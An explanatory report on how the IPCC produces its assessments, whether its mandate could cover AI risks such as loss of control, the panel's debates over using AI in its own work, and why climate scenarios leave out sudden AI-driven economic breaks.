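# The mandate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the question of assessing risks from artificial intelligence

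## What the IPCC is and how it makes an assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the international body that assesses research on human-caused climate change for governments. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988. Negotiators under the UN climate convention rely on its reports. People also often cite the IPCC in the debate over who, if anyone, should assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of the world's governments. Much of that debate concerns details of the IPCC's procedure, especially how much say governments have in the text of its reports.

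A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows and how certain those findings are. The IPCC does not conduct research, run models or measure climate or weather (IPCC, 2024). It also does not recommend policy. Its reports may describe the consequences of different responses, but they leave the choice to governments, an approach the panel calls "policy-neutral".

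### Why governments made it intergovernmental

In 1985 WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions convened a conference of climate scientists at Villach, in Austria, which drew widely quoted conclusions about the prospect of global warming. The three organisations then set up an advisory group with two experts from each, but it never gained much standing. *Origin and Design*, Skodvin's chapter in a Cambridge volume on the IPCC, cites an observer who likened the group's six members to private consultants to the heads of the three sponsors. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Other American agencies took the problem more seriously, and the agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessment. WMO's Executive Council asked for one in May 1987, and the IPCC followed the next year.

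Governments were given a role partly so that more countries would trust the results. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Control was also a motive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes the design to the Reagan administration's fear of more strong statements from independent scientists and its preference for a body under the direct control of government representatives. Skodvin also thinks Washington probably wanted more control over the process. No earlier large scientific assessment had given governments such a role.

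The members of the IPCC are states, and there were 195 of them in January 2024. Their representatives meet as the Panel, which takes all major decisions, and they elect a Bureau of scientists to guide the technical work. Hundreds of unpaid scientists write the reports in three Working Groups: Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning the reduction of emissions. A separate task force looks after the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gases. The Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) appeared between 2021 and 2023, and the cycle for the Seventh (AR7) began in July 2023.

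### One report, stage by stage

Each Working Group contributes a volume to an Assessment Report, and every volume goes through the same stages. The rules for these stages are in an appendix to the panel's founding principles. This report uses the version that the IPCC (2013) adopted at Batumi.

Work on a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts, the Working Group's Bureau selects the participants, and the participants draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and, if so, sets its scope, outline, budget and schedule. The Panel's power over the schedule has led to a long dispute about the AR7 timetable.

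Governments fight over a report's outline, even though it contains little more than chapter titles and indicative bullet points. De Pryck, who watched the Panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes in *Governmental Approval* how delegates consider the ways different audiences might read single terms. Some delegations have opposed the words "fossil fuel", and some have opposed any reference to countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. Governments can narrow a report before its authors are chosen, although the authors keep a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

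Governments nominate authors and the Bureau chooses among them. It may also add people it knows through their publications. The Bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mixture of people with and without IPCC experience. It must include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Skodvin worries that nomination by states leaves room for criteria other than scientific merit. The Bureau's freedom to choose people whom governments did not nominate partly addresses this worry.

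The authors then write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, these reviewers apply for the role and the panel accepts them based on relevant expertise. The authors consider every comment and produce a second draft, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists will read. Experts and governments review both for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single combined set of comments. Each chapter has two or more Review Editors, who cannot be authors of that chapter and who check that the writing team has dealt with the reviewers' comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

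Leclerc, in *Procedures*, traces the post of Review Editor to a controversy in 1996, when several American scientists accused lead authors of the Second Assessment Report of breaking the rules to weaken sceptical views, and pressure groups spread the accusation. The panel created the post as a safeguard, and Leclerc finds that it has also responded to later attacks on its credibility by adding procedures. These additions make the process slower and more complex.

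The next stage, government approval of the summary, sets the IPCC apart from an ordinary scientific review. Governments comment in writing on the final draft and then meet as a Working Group to approve it, which in IPCC usage means that delegates discuss and agree on every line. This usually takes a week, or two weeks when the session is online. Authors sit on a podium, hear each request and propose wording. If only a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair may send them to a huddle at the back of the hall. If many do, the matter goes to a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If no wording satisfies everyone, the text or the minutes can record the disagreement, or governments can agree to delete the passage.

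Accounts differ on who has the last word on the summary. The Climate Service Center's *IPCC made easy* (2023) says that the authors decide whether a proposed amendment is scientifically correct. The written procedures call only for consultation with the chapters' leading authors, to keep the summary consistent with the underlying report. De Pryck describes a practice between the two. Delegates rarely get to impose a change that the authors reject, because doing so would expose the panel to severe criticism, but the authors come under strong pressure to compromise, and deletions have left many of them frustrated. In the Fifth Assessment Report (2014), governments clashed over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, because it bore on the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. A paragraph on climate justice in the same cycle survived only after its authors threatened to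 resign. Such episodes are exceptions, and De Pryck judges that most government comments make the text clearer.

The full report goes through a less detailed procedure. The Working Group "accepts" it, which means that the report as a whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the cover must include the words "but not approved in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, but after acceptance they may make only minor edits and the changes needed for consistency with the summary. The Panel then accepts the summary, which it cannot change because every government was free to attend the session that approved it. The Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the three volumes, has a separate procedure in which the Panel approves the summary line by line and adopts the longer text section by section, about a page at a time.

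Approving an IPCC report does not commit a government to believing its findings. After the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C was approved, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. The Government of Canada's *About the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* explains consensus among the authors as agreement that the report fairly represents the state of knowledge at the time, which does not require them all to hold the same view.

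### What the authors may cite

Authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies, research institutes and international organisations, and the IPCC notes that practical experience with cutting emissions or adapting to warming often appears only in such sources. Authors must check the quality of these sources themselves. They must also provide a copy of any that are not publicly available, which reviewers can ask to see. The procedures treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources for scientific information, and they rule out blogs, social networks, broadcasts and personal communications. The ban on blogs would be a serious constraint in AI safety, where researchers publish a fair amount of their work as blog posts.

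Each Working Group also sets a cut-off date by which a journal must have accepted a paper. For AR6 the date fell roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft. Both rounds of review were over by then, but governments still had to comment on the final draft of the summary and approve it, so a report already lacks the most recent research when it appears. The IPCC corrects mistakes, but its error protocol covers only those that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so a finding that newer research has overtaken stands until the next report.

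Each assessment covers a very large literature. AR6 cites over 66,000 sources, and the chapter *Reports* in the Cambridge volume records that Working Group I's contribution grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. With so much to check, errors have sometimes got through. Early in 2010, critics exposed a gross error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers in the Fourth Assessment Report, more than two years after its publication. The embarrassment helped bring about an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, and tighter rules on sources.

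### How the authors say how sure they are

The IPCC attaches terms from a fixed vocabulary, called calibrated language, to its main findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the current system, and the IPCC kept it for AR6.

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this step, though more evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence. The confidence level describes how well founded the finding is and should not be read as a percentage. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, the team reports only those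 two ratings, without a confidence level.

Where statistics, models or expert judgement can support a number, the authors may use a second scale, for likelihood:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

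The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, and authors are not allowed to use it to mean that they do not know.

One finding in the summary of Working Group I's 2021 report uses both scales. According to the summary, it is virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s, and there is high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, which the guidance allows for the trend only if confidence in the underlying evidence is already high. The statement about the cause has only a qualitative confidence rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating an effect and its cause separately, because a team can be more confident in one than in the other.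 References after the finding lead back to the chapters, where the team must give what the guidance calls a traceable account of how it weighed the evidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also give guidance for harder cases than heatwaves. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. They encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution, because an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. They accept formal surveys of expert opinion as a basis for probabilities. But where the processes behind a quantity are poorly known or can't be measured, authors should not give even a confidence level and should explain what the outcome depends on.

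The gravest outcomes debated for AI raise all of these difficulties at once. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes futures in which people survive but never recover those prospects. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control of them. This could lead to an existential catastrophe, but a system could also escape control permanently and do only limited harm.

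## What the IPCC's mandate covers and where AI enters it

Some people argue that the IPCC can't assess the risks of AI because its mandate covers only climate change, and they are largely right. An AI system that escapes human control is not a climate problem, however dangerous it may be. But the IPCC may assess how much electricity AI uses and how AI can help to cut emissions. What else it may assess depends on the wording of its founding principles and on how governments apply them.

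### The wording of the mandate

The Panel approved the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* in 1998 and has amended them several times since. The first two paragraphs of the roughly two-page document contain the mandate. The wording discussed here is from IPCC (2013).

Paragraph 1 requires the IPCC to "concentrate its activities" on tasks that the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP give it, and on supporting the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which governments negotiate over the climate. "Concentrate" is weaker than "confine", so the paragraph does not strictly forbid other work. A proposal to study AI would still need either an instruction from one of those governing bodies or some use to the climate negotiations.

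Under paragraph 2, the IPCC assesses information that helps people understand the "risk of human-induced climate change", its potential impacts, and options for adaptation and mitigation. "Human-induced" describes the climate change, so a risk does not qualify merely because people caused it. The impacts and options also concern climate change, and the paragraph makes no exception for other kinds of risk, however severe.

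The loosest phrase in the paragraph, "relevant to understanding", lets authors use scientific, technical and socio-economic information from almost any field, as long as it helps explain climate change or the responses to it. The outlines for AR7, which governments agreed in the IPCC's *Decision adopted by the Panel* (2025), include interest groups, labour skills and lifestyles, none of which is climate science in the ordinary sense.

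Paragraph 2 also requires the IPCC to be neutral on policy. Authors could assess how much an efficiency standard for data centres would cut emissions, but not recommend one.

### Which questions about AI fall inside it

AI models run in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Where power stations burn coal or gas to supply it, they emit carbon dioxide, which is a cause of climate change and so clearly falls within paragraph 2. The IPCC may assess how much power data centres use, how fast that use might grow and how far a cleaner supply would reduce emissions.

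The mandate also covers AI used to cut emissions, such as software that matches the supply of wind power to demand, because it is an option for mitigation. A flood early-warning system that uses AI would count as an option for adaptation.

The IPCC may also assess the dangers of such options. The clearest precedent is solar radiation modification, a set of proposed methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The AR7 outline for Working Group II includes the risks of these methods, the management of those risks, and the ethics of using the methods. By the same reasoning, the IPCC could consider the danger that AI software running an electricity grid might fail or behave unpredictably, which would be a narrow assessment of AI risk.

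Loss of control of AI in general is outside the IPCC's mandate, because the harm would not come through the climate and keeping AI systems under human direction is neither adaptation nor mitigation. IPCC authors could consider how losing control of advanced AI would affect emissions, since it could transform the economy and is therefore arguably "relevant to understanding" the future climate. But it still would not be their job to judge how likely AI systems are to escape control, or how to prevent it.

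The IPCC already treats armed conflict this way. Working Group III's outline lists peace, security and conflict among the factors that can help or hinder mitigation, and nobody takes this as a mandate to assess the risk of war.

### What governments have asked the authors to cover

The IPCC's practice fits this reading. Working Group III's 2022 summary treats digital technology as a response to climate change and considers its side effects. It names AI, sensors and robotics among the digital technologies that can improve energy management and raise efficiency. It also warns that growing demand from the use of digital devices could cancel some of the gains, and it lists electronic waste and harm to labour markets among the possible drawbacks.

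The AR7 outlines do not mention AI. They cover 45 chapters across the three Working Groups, and governments agreed them in Hangzhou, China, at a session that ended on 1 March 2025. The closest reference is the last bullet point of Working Group III's Chapter 14, on links between sectors such as energy, transport and buildings. It lists digitalisation and communication technologies that help integrate these systems, "and their implications".

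Several governments had asked for more. IPCC sessions are closed, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, publishes summaries. According to its *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025), Brazil suggested a separate Working Group III chapter on digitalisation and digital technologies, and Austria wanted the chapter on energy systems to include the energy costs of digitalisation. In Working Group II, China, with Egypt and Brazil, asked for a mention of early-warning systems, digitalisation and AI as ways to improve countries' capacity to adapt. Switzerland warned that this could create a "hierarchy" between natural and technical solutions.

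None of these requests was fully met. Working Group II's chapter on adaptation options refers only to "various technologies", and the energy chapter has no bullet point on digitalisation. Even Chapter 14 was in doubt for a while, because Saudi Arabia and China proposed deleting it as redundant.

Authors can still write about AI despite its omission. Winston Chow, a Co-Chair of Working Group II, told delegates that an outline should guide the authors without influencing their findings. Authors can discuss data centres under the drivers of emissions in Working Group III's Chapter 2, or under trends in energy systems in Chapter 9. The omission is also weak evidence that governments considered AI risk and rejected it, because Brazil, Austria, China and Egypt were asking about digital technology as a tool or as a user of energy, which the mandate already covers.

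The Hangzhou debates give better evidence of how governments would receive a proposal on loss of control. Delegations repeatedly used the mandate to argue against topics much closer to climate change than AI is. Russia said national policies were beyond Working Group III's mandate, although France pointed out that AR6 had a chapter on them. The words "national and subnational" were then removed from the policy chapter's title. India objected that references to mitigation in the Working Group II outline were beyond that group's scope. When Saudi Arabia, China and India sought to delete a reference to sectoral policies, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC Vice-Chair, said losing the subject would be "a major step backwards".

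The agreed outlines also omit two broader terms under which the reports might have covered AI. Belgium and France wanted Working Group II to keep a reference to "polycrisis", the idea that several crises are under way at once and make each other worse. Belgium also suggested that Working Group III include "societal tipping points". Working Group I's chapter on abrupt change covers only the Earth system.

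### The IPCC's own use of AI

Whether the IPCC should use AI to prepare its reports is a separate question from whether it should assess AI. The Panel has spent far more time on the first, mainly because its authors can no longer keep up with the literature. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites evidence that the IPCC's first assessment drew on about 60% of the climate studies indexed in a major database, compared with about 15% for its sixth (AR6). Some of the fall may reflect a preference for better papers, but the lower share also raises the risk that authors miss important findings.

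AI can help sort papers by relevance. In one method, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from their labels to classify the rest. However, Al Khourdajie warns that current tools cannot judge the quality of a study or properly weigh conflicting results. IPCC authors have to do both before they can assign a level of confidence to a finding.

In Hangzhou, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, presented a proposal for one workshop on new methods of assessment, covering both AI and Indigenous and local knowledge. India called AI "extremely fraught as a tool for assessment" and asked for safeguards and wider discussion among governments. Kenya feared that AI would draw attention away from Indigenous and local knowledge, and Germany wanted any ideas about AI brought back to the Panel. The Panel settled on two workshops in the same place, one on diverse knowledge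 systems and the other on methods of assessment. One proposed aim of the methods workshop was to evaluate whether the IPCC could use AI in its processes and, if so, with what safeguards.

Al Khourdajie describes two roles the IPCC could take. As a "producer" it would develop its own AI tools, and as an "assessor" it would evaluate AI-generated analyses that others had published. An assessor would have to judge how reliable certain AI systems are, a question AI safety researchers also study. But it would judge them as tools for climate research, much as it already judges climate models.

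In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for how the choice might look by the end of the decade. The scenarios differ in how much society trusts AI and how much of the work AI does without human direction. They are presented as thought experiments, not predictions.

| Scenario | Trust in AI | Automation | A main difficulty for the IPCC |
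|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | High | Authors turn into checkers of AI output, and a cycle of five to seven years seems obsolete |
| Superior truth machine | High | Low | Outside groups use AI to produce rival "shadow" versions of the reports |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Low | Authors face a flood of papers but fear that AI tools would cost them credibility |
| Public backlash | Low | High | Any use of AI gives critics a way to discredit the report |

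All of these face the same difficulty, because speed and coverage are only part of what the IPCC provides. Buck and colleagues argue that its value also comes from the discussions in which hundreds of researchers, and then governments, agree on an account of climate change. Negotiators rarely dispute that account afterwards. A summary written quickly by AI might lack this standing even if it were accurate.

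An official chatbot could also give two policymakers slightly different answers about melting permafrost, when the purpose of an IPCC report is to give everyone the same answer. Restricting AI has drawbacks too, since translation and writing tools could help authors whose first language is not English. Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to settle somewhere between banning AI and requiring its use.

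They also touch on AI systems that do not act as people intend, both as a question that AI agents raise and as a possible cause of a public backlash, but they do not propose that the IPCC assess that danger. Their most useful point for understanding the mandate is that any comprehensive policy on AI would need the consensus of member governments in plenary. If the Panel needs consensus to decide how its authors may use AI, it would surely need it too to add AI risk to the subjects it assesses.

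### What it would take to widen the mandate

Advocates of an international AI assessment usually propose a new body modeled on the IPCC, rather than asking the IPCC itself to assess existential risk from AI. If governments wanted the IPCC to do it, they would probably have to change or work around the first two paragraphs of the Principles.

The IPCC's parent bodies could give it a new task. Paragraph 1 names the WMO's Executive Council and UNEP's Governing Council, which the UN Environment Assembly has since replaced. A resolution from them would satisfy paragraph 1, but the IPCC's role under paragraph 2 would still be to assess climate change. The parent bodies would also have to explain why organisations responsible for weather and the environment were commissioning work on the control of AI.

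The Panel decides whether to amend paragraph 2 and must use its "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If it cannot reach consensus on a procedural issue, the WMO's General Regulations apply. Paragraph 10, which contains these rules, does not make clear whether a change to the IPCC's role would count as procedural. A government that opposed the change would probably argue that it does not.

The Panel could also create a new Working Group or task force, since it sets their mandates. This would provide authors and a budget, but paragraph 2 would apply to the new group as it does to the existing ones.

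A special report may be an easier route, because it deals with a single topic and leaves the permanent structure alone. The Panel could commission one on AI and emissions, but one on loss of control would meet the same objection as before, because the Panel has to apply its framework for prioritising special reports in accordance with the Principles. It adopted this framework for the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. According to the IPCC, the framework guides the Panel without binding it, and the Panel considers each new report case by case. The climate convention can also prompt a special report, as it did when its member states invited the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

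The IPCC also publishes shorter Technical Papers, which the climate convention can request. These may use only material already in IPCC reports, so they cannot introduce a subject the reports left out.

The obvious time to amend the Principles is their regular review, due at least every five years. The Panel took it up in Bangkok in March 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes general agreement at the outset that the Principles and procedures had worked well. Delegates first suggested targeted changes, but these gave way to calls for a comprehensive review with no time limit. In the end the Panel noted "the diversity of views" and agreed, in the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), to consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate", without setting a date.

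At the same session, the Panel could not agree on the minutes of the previous three sessions and left the AR7 timetable unsettled. While it is this divided, it is unlikely to take on a subject as contested as AI risk. Governments that wanted to add AI would also have to reopen the text of the mandate, and others might then try to narrow it, for instance by restricting what authors may write about national policies.

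A special report on how AI affects emissions would avoid that danger because it would need no amendment, but it would still need money and authors. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, warned the Bangkok session that the IPCC's trust fund was spending more than it received, with the busiest part of the AR7 cycle approaching.

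## Why climate scenarios contain no sudden technological break

The IPCC's mandate allows its authors to consider how advanced AI might change future emissions. But the panel runs no models of its own, so it relies on scenarios from outside research groups. A scenario is a plausible and consistent description of how the world might develop, usually with quantitative projections. If nobody has modelled a future and published the result, it cannot appear in an IPCC report, however likely it is.

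The standard climate scenarios include no discontinuous technological scenario, in which a technology breaks the past trend of growth or social order within years, not decades. Examples would be AI that multiplied the world's output in ten years or AI that caused a collapse. The omission has several causes, mostly to do with how researchers build scenarios and what they need them for.

### How scenarios reach the IPCC

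The IPCC used to commission scenarios itself. For a special report in 2000, it commissioned forty from modelling groups, with a common design meant to cover a wide range of emissions. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* describes how this arrangement ended. At a workshop in 2005, critics saw a potential conflict of interest in the panel both creating and assessing scenarios, especially as many modellers were also IPCC authors. For its Fourth Assessment Report, the panel put out an open call for scenarios. From the Fifth onwards, it also gave up control of the baselines, which are projections without new climate policies, used by modellers to measure a policy's effect.

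The separation is looser in practice. *Scenarios* (2022), another chapter in the Cambridge volume on the IPCC, credits the panel with orchestrating the development of emissions scenarios and the social and economic assumptions behind them. Nappo also points out that Working Group III still depends on the modellers' know-how to build its database.

For AR6, researchers submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios to Working Group III, and nearly 1,700 passed its checks. A scenario had to report certain basic quantities, and its figures for emissions and for energy from each main source had to fit the historical record. Those checks would not by themselves exclude a technological break, since a model run in which growth took off in 2035 could pass if it matched the recent past.

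The procedure for AR7 is even more open. The IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, from a Working Group III chapter team, asks colleagues to report scenarios they have published. The panel will not rely on a single database this time, and the letter also invites qualitative futures, which have a narrative but no model. The main community database for global scenarios is stricter. The *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, from the modellers' consortium IAMC, requires a formal quantitative model and a projection to at least 2040. It particularly encourages scenarios that depart from middle-of-the-road assumptions.

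Submissions for the first draft were due by 29 September 2026, but the authors will consider later ones for the second draft in 2027. A research group that had modelled a technological break could therefore still submit its work, and the authors would decide whether to use it.

### From a storyline to a temperature

Most of the scenarios the IPCC assesses start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines of population, economic growth and technology to 2100 that climate researchers use as common inputs. Their designers arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. Demographers and economists then projected population and income for each one.

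The table below gives population figures from *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* (Welch, 2024). The last column, from *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (Zhang, 2026), shows radiative forcing, which is roughly how much extra energy the atmosphere would trap, in watts per square metre, in 2100 if governments adopted no new climate policies.

| Storyline | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting | Population in 2100 | Forcing in 2100 |
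|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | Low | 7 billion | 5 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | 9 billion | 6.5 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | High | High | 13 billion | 7 |
| SSP4, inequality | Low | High | 9 billion | 6.5 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | 7 billion | 8.5 |

The storylines differ a great deal in how rich people become. Welch gives an average income in 2100 of $21,000 in SSP3, $60,000 in SSP2 and $139,000 in SSP5. People in SSP5 are 6.6 times as rich as people in SSP3. But the projections run from 2005 to 2100, and over 95 years a difference of only about two percentage points in annual growth produces a gap of that size. An economy growing at 30% a year would become 6.6 times as large in a little over seven years.

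An integrated assessment model turns the storyline into emissions. It is a computer model that links the economy, energy use, emissions and warming. According to Nappo, the core of such a model typically calculates world output from labour, capital and productivity, and further modules add detail on land use, energy demand and fuel reserves. The models that now inform Working Group III take a climate target as given and compute the cheapest way to reach it.

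Modellers set the cost of each technology in these models, how much of it the world can deploy and how quickly it can spread. Many of these quantities have no long records, so modellers rely on observed trends, expert judgement, comparison with other models and tests of whether a model can reproduce the past.

In the last step, climate models calculate how much warming the emissions cause. The most detailed models take so much computing time that researchers can run them for only a handful of scenarios, and they use much simpler versions to estimate the warming for the rest.

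The whole process is slow. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, report that in the round before AR6, the first economic model runs began in 2015 and the final climate runs were not finished until 2020. By then, several of the projected years had already passed. A technology that transformed the economy in five years would make the scenarios outdated before anyone had assessed them.

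### What very fast growth does to the arithmetic

A simple formula, known as the Kaya identity, shows where technology comes in. It splits the carbon dioxide (CO2) from energy use into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right except the emissions cancels out. For example, if 8 billion people have an average income of $20,000 a year, use one kilowatt-hour of energy for each dollar, and emit 0.24 kilograms of CO2 for each kilowatt-hour, they emit about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The figure of 0.24 kilograms is about the level Zhang gives for 2010.

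Technology can change each of the last three factors. It makes workers more productive, which raises income. More efficient machines reduce the energy needed per dollar, and cleaner power reduces the CO2 per unit of energy. In the standard scenarios these changes are gradual. Zhang examined 126 SSP scenarios from six modelling teams and found that CO2 per unit of energy falls to half its initial level by 2100 in about 90% of them. The European Union, which Zhang describes as the fastest region to decarbonise, took almost sixty years to halve its 1965 level. The fall is faster than that in about 70% of the scenarios. Modellers therefore allow technology to improve faster than it has in the past, but still over decades.

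If income per person grows by 2% a year for 75 years, roughly the time left until the end of the century, it rises about 4.4-fold. If it grows by 30% a year, it rises about 13.8-fold in ten years, an increase that would take about 132 years at 2%. The world economy has never grown at anything like 30% a year, and the figure only illustrates how a break would affect the formula.

If the other three factors stayed the same, emissions after ten years of such growth would be about 530 billion tonnes a year. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that burning all the world's proven fossil fuel reserves would release 2,866 billion tonnes of CO2, so at that rate the reserves would run out in less than five and a half years. The other factors would therefore have to change. To keep emissions level, the CO2 released per dollar of income would have to fall by 93% over the ten years, which means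 halving about every two years and eight months. With growth of 2% a year, halving it every 35 years would be enough.

The formula can't be used to predict which of these things would happen. Energy use per dollar might collapse if most of the new income came from software and research, but it might hardly fall if the income came from building factories, robots and data centres. Faster engineering could make clean power cheap within a few years, or the mines and power grids it needs could take as long to build as they do now. Emissions could therefore end up several times higher than they are today or close to zero.

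Past data do not help much here, because modellers have only observed how energy use responds to income when economies grow by a few per cent a year or shrink in a recession. They could put 30% growth into the same equations, but no observation would support the result. The factors also depend on each other. Energy intensity is energy use per unit of income, so a mistake about growth also leads to a mistake about energy intensity. Nappo lists political upheavals and black swan events among the shocks to which the real world is very sensitive, and doubts that models built around incremental change can capture their effects.

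### Whether the reasons for leaving breaks out are good ones

Researchers who make climate scenarios do not present them as forecasts and usually decline to say how probable each one is. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that assigning probabilities would require methods and judgements on which the research community does not agree. They ask only that a scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that plausibility is subjective.

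This explains why nobody has assigned a probability to a technological break, but it is a poor reason for leaving one out. If scenarios are meant to explore, they should include some unlikely futures. Modellers leave a break out because they judge it implausible. A modeller who thinks a decade of 30% growth has a negligible chance will not build a scenario around it, and without probabilities there is no agreed way to dispute that judgement.

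Welch objects to the lack of probabilities for almost the opposite reason. Without them, he argues, someone could claim that a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance is as interesting as one with even odds. He considers all five SSP baselines implausible by historical standards and instead projects population, income per person and emissions per dollar from their own past trends. His central estimate is total emissions of about 4,200 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100, and he thinks totals below 3,000 or above 6,300 billion very unlikely.

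Welch's paper has not been peer reviewed, and he warns against treating his probabilities as exact. His method would also exclude a technological break more firmly than the SSPs do, because a projection from past trends gives almost no weight to something that has never happened. But his complaint also applies to people who want a break included. They should say roughly how likely they think it is, or explain why it deserves attention when many other unlikely futures get none.

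The need to fit models to data is a better reason, at least for leaving out a sudden boom. Past projections also suggest that the scenarios assumed too much growth. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compares baseline scenarios with what happened between 2005 and 2017. Actual emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the Fifth Assessment Report and 73% of the SSP baselines, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed. The population projections were quite accurate. Burgess and colleagues doubted that growth would catch up by 2100, and mentioned ageing populations, debt and the likelihood of further crises. Their data end well before the recent advances in AI, so the data can't show that growth will stay slow.

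For rich countries, most of the error in growth disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded, the years in which the financial crisis broke the trend. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, criticize the SSPs more generally for assuming that poor countries steadily catch up with rich ones and that no major disruption interrupts their growth. The history of the developing world looks nothing like this. As a result, even the most pessimistic SSP growth paths are too optimistic, and studies based on them probably underestimate how much climate change will hurt the poorest societies. They propose adding the likelihood of disruptions, based on the political conditions that have held back growth in the past.

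I find no good answer to this in the need for data, since the data are full of wars, crises and collapses.

An unprecedented economic boom is hard to model, but economies have broken down many times. If AI badly damaged an economy or a society, some of the effects might resemble breakdowns that researchers have studied.

*Climate futures require politics*, a commentary written with AR7 in mind, points out a related gap in integrated assessment models, which do not yet include the quality of institutions, the rule of law or the maintenance of peace in any systematic, quantitative way. The storylines mention such things, and SSP3 is about nationalism and conflict, but the models have no variables for them. This also affects how the models treat technology, because governments can speed up, tax or ban a new technology. According to Nappo, AR6 found that the institutional and socio-economic side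 of the most ambitious scenarios was harder to achieve than the technological side.

Researchers also need their results to be comparable. A study of crop failures and a study of sea levels are easier to combine if both start from the same few scenarios. A climate model responds only to emissions and land use, whatever their causes. Van Vuuren and colleagues call their storylines illustrative because many different societies could produce similar emissions. Climate modellers would therefore learn nothing new from a technological break that left emissions within the usual range, so it makes sense for them to spend their computing time on something else.

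That argument is much weaker for Working Group III, which considers well over a thousand scenarios to assess which ways of cutting emissions would work. Around 90% of the AR6 scenarios used the middle-of-the-road storyline, SSP2. Nappo notes that the cheapest strategy in that world may not be the cheapest in a more troubled one. Nuclear power, for example, needs large upfront investments and a good deal of international cooperation.

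Agreement among the models does not solve this problem. AR6 reported that emissions peak before 2025 at the latest in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, and this finding is credible largely because many different models reached it. But when models share an assumption, their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right. AR6 also rated scenarios for feasibility, largely by how unprecedented their pace of change was, so a scenario with a technological break would score badly almost by definition.

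The last reason is the IPCC's wish to stay neutral on policy. If Working Group III commissioned scenarios, it would have to decide which futures deserved study, and its critics could accuse it of taking sides. Nappo shows that accepting whatever researchers submit spares it many of these decisions. But nobody makes sure the submitted scenarios cover the important possibilities. Modellers chose SSP2 so often partly because it seemed the most plausible storyline, and partly because low temperatures are easier to reach under it in their models.

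Nappo leans towards reform and considers, among other options, a collection of scenarios designed in advance. Such a design could include a technological break, but it would also reopen the dispute of 2005. Governments already argue over single words in an outline, so they would probably argue over this design too.

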